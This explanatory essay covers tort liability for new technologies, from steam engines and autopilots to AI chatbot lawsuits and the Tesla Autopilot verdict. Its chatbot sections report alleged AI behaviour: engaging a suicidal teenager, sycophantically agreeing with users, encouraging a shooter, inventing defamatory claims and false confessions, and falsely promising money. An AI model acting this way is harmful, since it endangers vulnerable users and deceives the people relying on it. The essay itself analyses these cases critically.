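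Early victims can also lose because nobody yet understood the danger. In August 2004, police in Del Rey Oaks, California, shocked Michael Rosa seven or eight times with Taser stun guns, and he later died (Kennedy, 2014). His family sued the manufacturer for failing to warn about the risk of a fatal change in blood chemistry. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2012 because the risk was not knowable from the science available when it sold the weapon. The court applied the ordinary rule on warnings, which would have protected the maker of a new drug in the same way. But because that rule depends on accumulated knowledge, it will favour the makers of new products over the makers of old ones. In *Who Knew?*, Kennedy uses the case to ask what counts as knowable for complex new products.

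The last of Graham's patterns is a shortage of lawsuits. When people and their lawyers do not know whether they have a claim, they may not bring one, so the uncertainty continues. In 1905 a four-page article could summarise all the cases on liability for car accidents, but by 1936 the subject would have needed an encyclopaedia. A shortage of claims also gives the few early decisions more influence. Graham's evidence comes from a small set of technologies, so it shows that these patterns occur, but not how often.

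### Steam power and the rise of negligence

Technology may also change the general rule. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that waves of new technology explain the most important changes in American accident law. In Gifford's model, the law adopts strict liability, negligence, or no-fault compensation with limited damages depending on how often an invention injures people, how severe the injuries are, how hard it is to prove liability, and how much the invention benefits society.

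According to Gifford, American law nominally imposed strict liability before industrialisation, though few injured people sued. Locomotives and factory machines then struck with far more force than people or farm animals had, causing injuries so severe that strict liability would have been very costly for railways and other industries that the public valued. By the middle of the nineteenth century, courts required proof of negligence. Factory accidents later led to workers' compensation, and car accidents led to no-fault schemes in some states. Courts also adopted strict product liability, but later largely returned to fault-based tests. Gifford expects automated vehicles to eventually be covered by a scheme similar to workers' compensation, in which victims do not have to prove fault.

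*Brown v. Collins* (1873) fits this account. A railway engine frightened a pair of horses, which bolted onto the plaintiff's land and broke a post. Justice Doe of the New Hampshire Supreme Court assumed the horses' driver had used ordinary care and refused to impose liability without fault, partly because doing so would penalise careful people for accidents that come with progress.

English courts had the same machines and a closely related common law, so their decisions are a good check on the theory. Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, traces modern negligence back to horse-drawn coaches. Between 1750 and 1830, better roads and carriages raised coach speeds from 4–5 miles an hour to 10–14, and collisions increased. English procedure then had two forms of action, Trespass for direct injuries and Case for indirect ones. Coachmen rarely had enough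 money to be worth suing, and only Case allowed a victim to sue the coachman's employer. Claimants therefore wanted to use Case even though it required proof of negligence, and in *Williams v. Holland* (1833) the court let them do so even after a direct collision, if it was unintentional. Technology did help to bring about the negligence rule in England, but the technology was coaches rather than steam, and the change helped victims to reach a defendant who could pay.

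English judges also extended strict liability at the height of the industrial period. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a reservoir owner liable for flooding a neighbour's mine although the owner had not been personally careless. Dam failures had killed 78 people at Holmfirth in 1852 and at least 238 at Sheffield in 1864, and Oliphant finds it plausible that public anger influenced the decision. This is awkward for Gifford's model, in which severe injuries pushed American law towards negligence, because in England they may have pushed the law towards strict liability.

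Even a single technology, the steam engine, could be subject to several rules. A railway passenger had to prove carelessness, as coach passengers already did. A farmer whose haystack caught fire from a locomotive's sparks could recover damages without proving it, unless Parliament had authorised the railway to run steam engines. Parliament nearly always had, so most farmers had to prove carelessness too. Owners of traction engines on the road had no such protection. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), Lord Bramwell said that if a dangerous machine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, its use "ought to be suppressed". Sparks from a locomotive and a traction engine cause the same kind of fire, so these differences came from the victim's contract and the defendant's legal authority.

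Lawyers at first expected courts to treat motor vehicles like traction engines. But in *Wing v. London General Omnibus Company* (1909), after a bus skidded on a greasy road and a passenger hurt her foot, the Court of Appeal required proof of negligence. The judges accepted that motor buses tended to skid, but said that they braked better than horse-drawn buses and had no horses to take fright. They added that it was not the court's job to decide which vehicle was safer. English law has applied negligence to road accidents ever since, while most other European countries have adopted stricter rules for the same cars.

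Historians also dispute the starting point. The legal historian Morton Horwitz claimed that nineteenth-century judges abandoned strict liability to subsidise industry. Peter Karsten and Gary Schwartz, whose objections Open Casebook summarises, deny that the courts were so friendly to defendants. Gifford also rejects Horwitz's emphasis on class, but accepts that the law moved from strict liability to negligence. Oliphant considers that account a serious distortion, because fault liability mostly applied where there had been no liability at all. Oliphant gives technology a narrower role, arguing that industrial accidents more often involved strangers, so courts needed a duty of care that did not depend on an existing relationship.

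Workers' compensation supports Gifford better, although machines alone did not bring it about. English workers won few claims, partly because judges assumed that employees accepted the risk of one another's carelessness. Unions challenged this rule in court and lost. Parliament extended the vote in 1867, and workplace accidents became an election issue. The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made employers pay injured workers half their previous earnings, up to £1 a week, regardless of fault. The Act came sixty years after the first recorded English claim by an injured worker against an employer.

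Together, the English cases suggest that new machines put pressure on general rules but don't determine how courts or legislatures will respond. Gifford's four factors are a reasonable list of what lawmakers will argue about, but a weak basis for predicting which liability rule will eventually apply to an AI system.

### Aircraft and autopilots

The law openly treated aircraft differently almost from the beginning. The Uniform State Law for Aeronautics, an American model statute of 1922, made aircraft owners liable for injuries on the ground without proof of negligence, and many states adopted it. The first Restatement of Torts classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity in 1938. As aviation became safer and more familiar, this view lost support. The body that drafted the model statute withdrew it in 1943, and more courts began to require proof of negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft*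 (1987), the Washington Supreme Court required a Seattle property owner to prove negligence after a plane crash-landed on the property, even though the second Restatement still recommended strict liability.

Britain kept its special rule. The Air Navigation Act 1920 stopped landowners from suing merely because an aircraft had flown over their land at a reasonable height. In return, it made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 keeps both rules, so in England the victim of a crash like the one in *Crosby* would not have to prove carelessness.

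In a case from the 1940s, a military plane on autopilot hit a small plane carrying a couple, and the court held that the pilot had a duty to monitor the system even when the autopilot was flying. The law professor Ryan Calo describes the case in Popular Science's *The Secret History Of American Robot Law*. He says that litigants invoked the precedent into the 1990s, when autopilots could do far more than the mechanical device in the original case.

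Elish and Hwang reached a similar conclusion in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of responsibility in automated aviation. They found that blame for accidents stayed largely with pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. The rule is neutral as written, since it requires reasonable care from anyone in charge of a dangerous machine. It made sense for early autopilots, which could hold a course but could not detect other aircraft. Its fairness depends on whether the pilot has enough information and time to intervene. If courts keep assuming that pilots have both, manufacturers may escape their share of the blame.

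### Which differences lasted

Special treatment tended to last where a legislature had settled a conflict between organised groups. Workers' compensation guaranteed employees payment and spared employers unpredictable damages, so both sides had reasons to keep it. British landowners and airlines had their own bargain, and American cable companies received a statutory licence with fixed conditions and fees. In 1994 Congress also barred most claims against manufacturers over light aircraft more than eighteen years old, a technology-specific rule that gave them lighter liability than other manufacturers.

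Differences that judges created were more likely to fade, provided that enough cases followed. Car accidents became so common that courts had constant opportunities to discard rules about horses. Autopilot collisions were much rarer, which may help explain why courts kept using a decision about a primitive device for half a century. *Rylands* is an exception to this pattern, because its strict liability survives in English law even though judges did not apply it to ordinary motoring. These examples are well known but not a representative sample, and historians have less reason to write about inventions that courts fitted into existing law without trouble.

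Sometimes a new technology changed the law for other products too. Before *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), someone injured by a defective product in New York generally had no negligence claim against a manufacturer that had sold it through a dealer. The court allowed such a claim over a car with a defective wheel, and the principle spread to ordinary products and other states. Cars received no lasting privilege or penalty, since makers of other products became liable to their customers on the same basis.

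A rule can also stay the same on paper while courts apply it more strictly. British drivers have had to carry liability insurance since 1930, and in 1971 Lord Denning admitted that judges "see to it" that a driver is liable unless the driver can prove a high standard of care and skill. Oliphant considers such candour exceptional. In the United States, Gifford finds that insurers often settle routine car claims by formula, and pay some people who might lose if negligence law were applied strictly. The legal test alone would not show that car accidents are treated differently from other accidents, such as a fall from a ladder.

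## Whether an AI system is a product, a service or speech

Ladders and cars are plainly products, so a person injured by a broken ladder or failed brakes can sue over the defect without arguing about how to classify them. Someone who blames a chatbot for an injury may have to persuade a court that it is a product before the court will consider whether it was defective. This is the first difference between the law for AI in cars and the law for conversational AI.

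The 1965 Restatement, which Florida and many other states adopted, does not define a product but gives examples, including an automobile, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 version defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and lets courts include other things, such as electricity, when people obtain and use them in much the same way. Product liability law can cover driving software easily because the software comes inside a car. If it steers the car into a wall, the claimant can call the car defective, and the court does not have to decide whether the code itself is a product. A chatbot, by contrast, usually reaches users as text over a network. American courts long tended to treat software as a service and information as a set of ideas, and strict product liability traditionally covers neither. The European Union's revised product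 liability directive avoids the problem by naming software as a product.

The American decisions about ideas mostly concern books, films and games. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a chatbot case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, reviewed several. In *Watters v. TSR*, a federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability "to words or pictures" in Dungeons and Dragons literature. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive ideas. Courts in these cases treat the physical object as a product, but not the ideas it communicates. A game disc that shattered and cut someone's hand would be a product, but a story on the disc that gave someone a terrible idea would not.

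A claimant who cannot use strict product liability can usually still sue for negligence. Losing strict liability matters less for claims about designs and warnings, because the usual tests for both resemble negligence. But the claimant loses some practical advantages. Strict liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer gets less help from showing that it took the same precautions as its competitors. In a negligence case, the developer can also argue that it owed the injured person no duty, and a judge who agrees will end the case before a jury hears it. Florida's courts have extended strict liability to bystanders whom a product foreseeably injures, but a bystander who has to rely on negligence must first persuade the judge that the developer owed strangers a duty of care.

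### A chatbot as a product

Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots, called Characters, that play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. According to the complaint in *Garcia*, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He withdrew from his family, left the school basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the Character, including a request that he come home to her. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

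His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed an earlier language model at Google, which later supplied their company with computing services. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. They argued mainly that the app was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim. In May 2025 Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. At this pleading stage, the judge was deciding whether the claims could proceed if the alleged facts were true, and she found nobody liable.

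On the first argument, the judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from "defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company had hit the claimant, who said that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any idea the app conveyed.

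*Garcia* was harder because the complaint mixed the two kinds of allegation. The content allegations included the sexual conversations and the Characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and programmed its Characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to "type". The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so the mother could sue over the defects even if the harm to her son came from the conversations.

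However, this reasoning could also apply to a novel or a video game. The game in *Wilson* could inspire a stabbing only because somebody had designed it that way. Judge Conway's limit on the ruling prevents it from going so far, but a jury would then have had to work out how much of the harm came from the chatbot's design and how much from its expression. The missing age check is easier to assess, since jurors can ask whether a working check would have kept a 14-year-old out. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. Making a chatbot stutter is a design choice, but it may affect the user in much the same way as a stutter that a playwright writes into a part, which is an expressive choice.

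The ruling also leaves open how to classify a language model's general tendencies. Suppose a developer trains a model to agree with its users, and the model agrees with someone who is suicidal. The training is a choice about how the system works, like the choice of a brake material, but its result consists entirely of words. If courts classify such tendencies as design, most serious complaints about chatbots can become product claims. If courts classify them as expression, product liability will cover the app's age checks and menus but not the model's responses.

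The negligence claim against the company could proceed whether or not the app was a product. Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital might. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. The judge nevertheless found that they owed a duty on the facts alleged, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

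### Whether the output is speech

If a chatbot's words are protected speech, the company has a defence that no brake manufacturer could use. Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbots' output. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once asserted its customers' rights to challenge a law that prevented young men from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the heading above that discussion added "at this stage".

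The company had compared its Characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Judge Conway asked how they were similar. In her account, speech has to express something. She drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social networks moderate posts. Barrett thought that an algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular view carries out its owner's choice to exclude that view. She thought it less clear that any person with First Amendment rights has chosen a message if the owner tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second case.

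The judge declined to dismiss the case on the ground that the outputs are protected speech, but left the company free to raise that defence again with better arguments or more evidence. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news report, wrongly reported that she had found the outputs "are not protected speech". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, quotes the ruling correctly in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, but calls the First Amendment analysis cursory.

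FIRE reasonably argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if AI output has no protection, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. A law that banned chatbots from explaining how to obtain an abortion or criticise the president would clearly threaten the people asking, whether or not a human composed the answer. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's motion also cited a long line of precedent in which courts dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful media at the pleading stage, including claims that speech had led a minor to suicide or homicide.

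Those precedents involved words or scenes that a person had chosen, and nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell Setzer read. That difference might matter less than it seems, because the right at issue was the reader's. But protecting users' access to information does not obviously require protecting a company's decision to skip age checks. The First Amendment still lets people sue over fraud and defamation, so a ruling that chatbot output is speech would limit these lawsuits without necessarily ending them.

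No appeal court will decide the matter in *Garcia*. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one ended before trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 recorded a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

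Because the case settled, the best-known American authority on whether a chatbot is a product is still a trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges can follow but do not have to. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, suggested that such early victories might be "false hope" for claimants. These victories can still help claimants negotiate, because a company that loses a motion to dismiss must either settle or hand over its internal documents.

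### Section 230 and claims about design

Lawyers learned to write complaints about design in earlier cases against social networks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network.

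*Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025) shows how strong the defence can be. A child's guardian sued Snap, Verizon, Apple and a man named Anthony Omeire, with claims including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The Delaware Superior Court dismissed the case against the three companies. As Goldman explains in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, the judge looked past the labels on the claims. Omeire had created all the content at issue, and the complaint against the companies was essentially that they had let it circulate and reach the child.

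Chatbot companies are in a weaker position under Section 230 because their own systems compose the answers. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), by the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, discusses why the statute offers no protection for AI-generated content. The defendants' conduct in court is consistent with that view. The main defences in *Garcia* did not include Section 230, and Google did not rely on it when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation suit over its chatbots. A harder case may be an AI search tool that accurately repeats a false claim from someone's website. The company could argue that the website provided the information, but that argument would be poor if the tool had made up both the claim and the source.

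The same dangerous message can therefore have different legal consequences depending on where it came from. Section 230 will probably protect a social network if a stranger uses it to send the message to a teenager, but it probably won't protect a chatbot's developer if the chatbot generates the message. The statute draws the same line for other companies, although the result can look harsher for AI. A newspaper has immunity for readers' comments on its website but not for articles by its own reporters. Immunity depends on who created the information, and a chatbot's developer is more like a newspaper publishing its own articles than one hosting comments.

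A claimant suing a social network therefore focuses on design to show that the complaint is about the company's features and not about what other users posted, as it needs to be. A claimant suing a chatbot developer does so mainly to avoid the First Amendment and the old rule that ideas are not products.

Courts disagree about whether even social networks can be treated as products. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California court found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products by themselves. Later that year, a federal court in California examined the alleged defects in social media platforms one by one and decided that some of the platforms' functions resembled tangible property closely enough to support a product claim. That method is more useful than asking whether a whole app is a product. Judge Conway's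 distinction between the app and its ideas is a simpler version of it.

One of the social media cases reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The claimant alleged that the platforms had deliberately made themselves addictive to children. Snap and TikTok settled just before the trial, as the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reported, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. Unlike the ruling in *Garcia*, this was a decision on evidence, and it showed that jurors will accept a case about a platform's features instead of its users' posts. The verdict is of limited value to chatbot claimants because a finding of negligence does not make an app a product, one jury's verdict does not bind another court, and an appeal court could still decide that such a claim is really about what other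 people posted. That last objection is weaker against chatbot claimants, whose complaints concern the chatbot's output and not other users' posts.

### The ChatGPT injury suits

The next rulings may come from San Francisco, where families blame ChatGPT for suicides and other harm. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article reports a father's allegation that the chatbot's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to take his own life. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, filed three new suits in October. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the question before the court is whether the law can hold the developer responsible at all. The coordinated cases so far have no reported ruling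 on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the First Amendment protects its output.

The allegation about philosophical discussions would be difficult under Judge Conway's test. A book discussing whether life has meaning is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. The family would do better to allege that the system detected a child in distress and kept the conversation going, because that concerns how the product behaves towards a particular user, and a book cannot detect that its reader is in danger. Grouping the cases may make rulings on such allegations more consistent, but a mistake in one early ruling could then affect dozens of families.

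In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Classification could matter more here than it did in *Garcia*, because the people at the university were bystanders, whereas Sewell Setzer was a user. OpenAI's argument about duty is weaker against strict product liability than against negligence, since strict liability in Florida already covers bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures. A claimant who persuaded the court that ChatGPT was a product would still have to identify a defect and show that it caused the shooting despite the gunman's own decision to commit a crime. Judge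 Conway's finding that a company has a duty when it creates a foreseeable risk may help with the negligence claim, because it comes from a general Florida rule about risk rather than one specific to chatbots. But she was considering a company that allegedly knew its product was dangerous to its users, and a duty to protect strangers from a user would go further.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

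### Defamation

A defamation claimant accepts that words caused the harm and sues under the law of speech, so does not need to describe the words as a design defect. The claimant generally has to prove that the defendant, with some degree of fault, communicated a false and damaging statement about the claimant to someone else. In American law, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court imposed that requirement in 1964 to protect debate, and it rests on the assumption that a person decided to publish.

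In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the first important AI case, a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI before trial but after the parties had exchanged evidence, so the ruling carries more weight on the facts than one made at the pleading stage. The court asked whether a reasonable reader in the circumstances would have taken the output as fact, and whether the person who received it had believed it. The evidence included warnings ChatGPT had shown to users. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that ChatGPT could invent things. The court rejected this because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court discusses *Walters* at length in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

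Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had a better record of complaints. He first told Google on social media in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit covers 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record, and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

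In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. This too was a pleading-stage ruling, and the Delaware standard requires only that success be possible. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements or properly alleged any damage, and that nobody at the company had acted with actual malice.

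As part of his evidence, Starbuck alleged that Google's chatbot had produced output admitting that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was contradicting himself by accusing the system of constant fabrication and then believing it on these points. The judge replied that, with so little information about what the system could do, it was at least possible that it tracked its users and understood its own design.

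This probably overstates what chatbots can do. A language model does not normally have access to a count of everyone who received a particular falsehood, and it is likely to invent a precise number. The judge was following the ordinary instruction to assume the claimant's facts, and the parties can test the confession later. Still, a court would be unlikely to treat a car's dashboard message as evidence of what the manufacturer's executives intended. The novelty of the technology helped the claimant because the judge did not feel able to rule anything out.

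The letters to Google's legal department are much better evidence. When a newspaper prints a false statement, a claimant can ask what the writer and any editor who checked it knew, but when a chatbot first produces one, perhaps nobody at the company has seen it. A public figure will therefore struggle to prove actual malice about a first false answer. After a specific complaint, someone at the company does know, and a failure to act starts to look deliberate. Judge Adams recognised that little case law addressed how to connect this knowledge to the people responsible when an AI system produces the words, and left the matter for the evidence.

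If other courts take the same approach, the unchanged rule on malice will work rather like a system of notice and correction for AI companies. They will face little risk of liability to public figures until someone complains, and considerable risk afterwards. The rule works differently for newspapers because an editor knows what an article says before publishing it, while an AI company may not know what its model has written until it receives a complaint. Correction is also technically harder for AI companies. An editor can delete a sentence from an article, but a developer has to stop a model from producing new versions of a false story in response to prompts the developer cannot predict.

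### A chatbot as a professional service

For product liability purposes, companies tend to describe a chatbot as a service, but that description may cause them trouble under laws that restrict who can provide a service. *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, before a federal court in Illinois, tests this for legal advice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sets out the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. When she asked a year later about reopening it, her lawyer told her that she had signed away that right. She gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings in two lawsuits. One of the filings contained an invented citation.

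The insurer had to pay to respond to all this, and it is now suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. Because its loss is purely financial, an ordinary negligence claim is unattractive, but interference and aiding an abuse of process generally require knowledge or intent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT predicts words and can have neither. The insurer answers that it is suing the company, which trained the system and, it alleges, knew about the conversations through its monitoring. It also quotes OpenAI's account of a security incident, in which the company described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

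Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice while denying that it gives legal advice. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a book of legal forms also helps people who cannot afford a lawyer, and its publisher is not practising law. But ChatGPT read Dela Torre's letters and told her what to think of her lawyer, which is much closer to what a lawyer does. Kalish argues that an unlicensed friend who had given her the same help would clearly have broken the law.

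The insurer based its claim on a law about unlicensed individuals, although a later Illinois law, from 1917, prohibits corporations from providing legal services and seems a better fit. A ruling against the insurer might therefore reflect its choice of statute more than how the law treats AI. As of 9 October 2026, the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

Claimants are trying the same argument in medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A product claim over her death would depend on whether the system was defective, whereas the licensing argument depends on whether OpenAI should have been offering this kind of help at all, and would apply even if the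 system usually gave good advice.

A Chinese court has issued a final ruling on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. In early 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted it was right, said he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The judgment is not public, but lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarise it in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

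The promise of money did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality in China and there was no evidence that the company had used it to make such an offer. The court also refused to apply strict product liability. It reasoned that generated text has no stable standard of quality to inspect it against, and that strict liability would burden providers and hold back innovation. Liang therefore had to prove that the company was at fault. He could not, because it had prominently warned users that answers might be wrong and had used common industry methods to make them more accurate. Following ordinary industry practice is a less useful defence for a developer in a product case.

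The court's reasoning was specific to AI. It classified the chatbot as a service because China's 2023 rules on generative AI classify it that way, and it openly considered how liability would affect the industry. Judge Conway had no such statute and looked instead at the kind of defect the mother alleged. The facts also differed greatly, since Liang had received a wrong answer about a campus and had not shown any real loss.

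The two courts might be closer on a case like Sewell Setzer's. The Hangzhou court said companies must meet higher technical standards when they offer AI for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. A Chinese family that lost a child after months of conversation with a companion chatbot would still have to prove fault, but the company could not defend itself just by showing that its safeguards were average for a general-purpose chatbot.

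## How courts judge fault and defect in cars, medicine and chatbots

A court can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if they are average for the industry, depending on which legal test it applies. In a negligence case, the court compares the safeguards with what a careful person or company would do. Under the risk-utility test, it compares them with a better design, and under the consumer-expectations test, it compares them with what ordinary users expected.

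Suppose an AI system performs a task 10 million times and injures 100 people, and that human workers doing the same task would have injured 300. The developer could have spent $2 million on a redesign that reduced the injuries to 60, and each injury costs $200,000. The system passes a comparison with human workers, because it injures a third as many people. But it fails the risk-utility test, because the developer could have prevented 40 injuries, worth $8 million, for $2 million. It would fail even if human workers would have injured 3,000, because their injury rate doesn't affect whether the redesign was worth its price.

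The comparison also depends on which people the system is compared with. Some of those 300 injuries would be caused by drunk, tired or distracted people, and the legal standard is a reasonable person rather than an average one. If carelessness accounts for 250 of the injuries, careful people would have caused only 50. A company could then truthfully say that its system is safer than people, even though it does worse than the law expects of a person.

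We can't apply the consumer-expectations test until we know what users expected. One injury in 100,000 uses might seem very safe to someone who regarded the system as experimental, but alarming to someone who bought it because it was advertised as never failing.

### Cars with a driver

In the first lawsuit over a self-driving car to attract wide attention, Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors for negligence, much as he might have sued a careless driver. On 7 December 2017, he was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt. According to the complaint, which Lemberg Law quotes, the car moved left, Nilsson rode ahead, and the car then veered back and knocked him down. General Motors said Nilsson had been riding between lanes and had brushed the side of the car, and an accident report blamed him for overtaking unsafely, according to Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist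 over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018). General Motors settled within six months without admitting fault, so no court decided whether an automated car has to drive as well as a careful person.

The most important American verdict so far concerns a car that still needed a driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Autopilot steered the car and limited its speed to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm about them and did not brake. The car hit the Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee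 told the emergency operator that he had been looking down.

These facts come from Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Tesla asked her to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was the only real cause of the crash. He had admitted that watching the road was his job, and the claimants' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

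That argument compares the Tesla with an ordinary car, but the claimants compared it with a Tesla with a better Autopilot. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, already blocked use on unsuitable roads, and federal accident investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. The claimants also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers' attention. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He had often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using it.

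Bloom let the jury decide the design claim. An injury can have several legal causes, and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. The claimants did not have to prove with certainty that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road in a different car. A separate manufacturing-defect claim failed because the car matched Tesla's intended design, as the defence firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains.

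Tesla also argued that it did not need to warn anyone about driving without looking, since the danger was obvious. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not have been obvious to buyers. The name Autopilot suggested a more capable system, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called cars with Autopilot safer than human drivers. McGee knew his car could not drive itself, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla's publicity may have helped create the expectations that the jury would judge it by.

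In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, Electrek reported. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in earlier Autopilot cases were not third parties. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car, so Tesla could not argue that they had misused Autopilot or accepted its risks.

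In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

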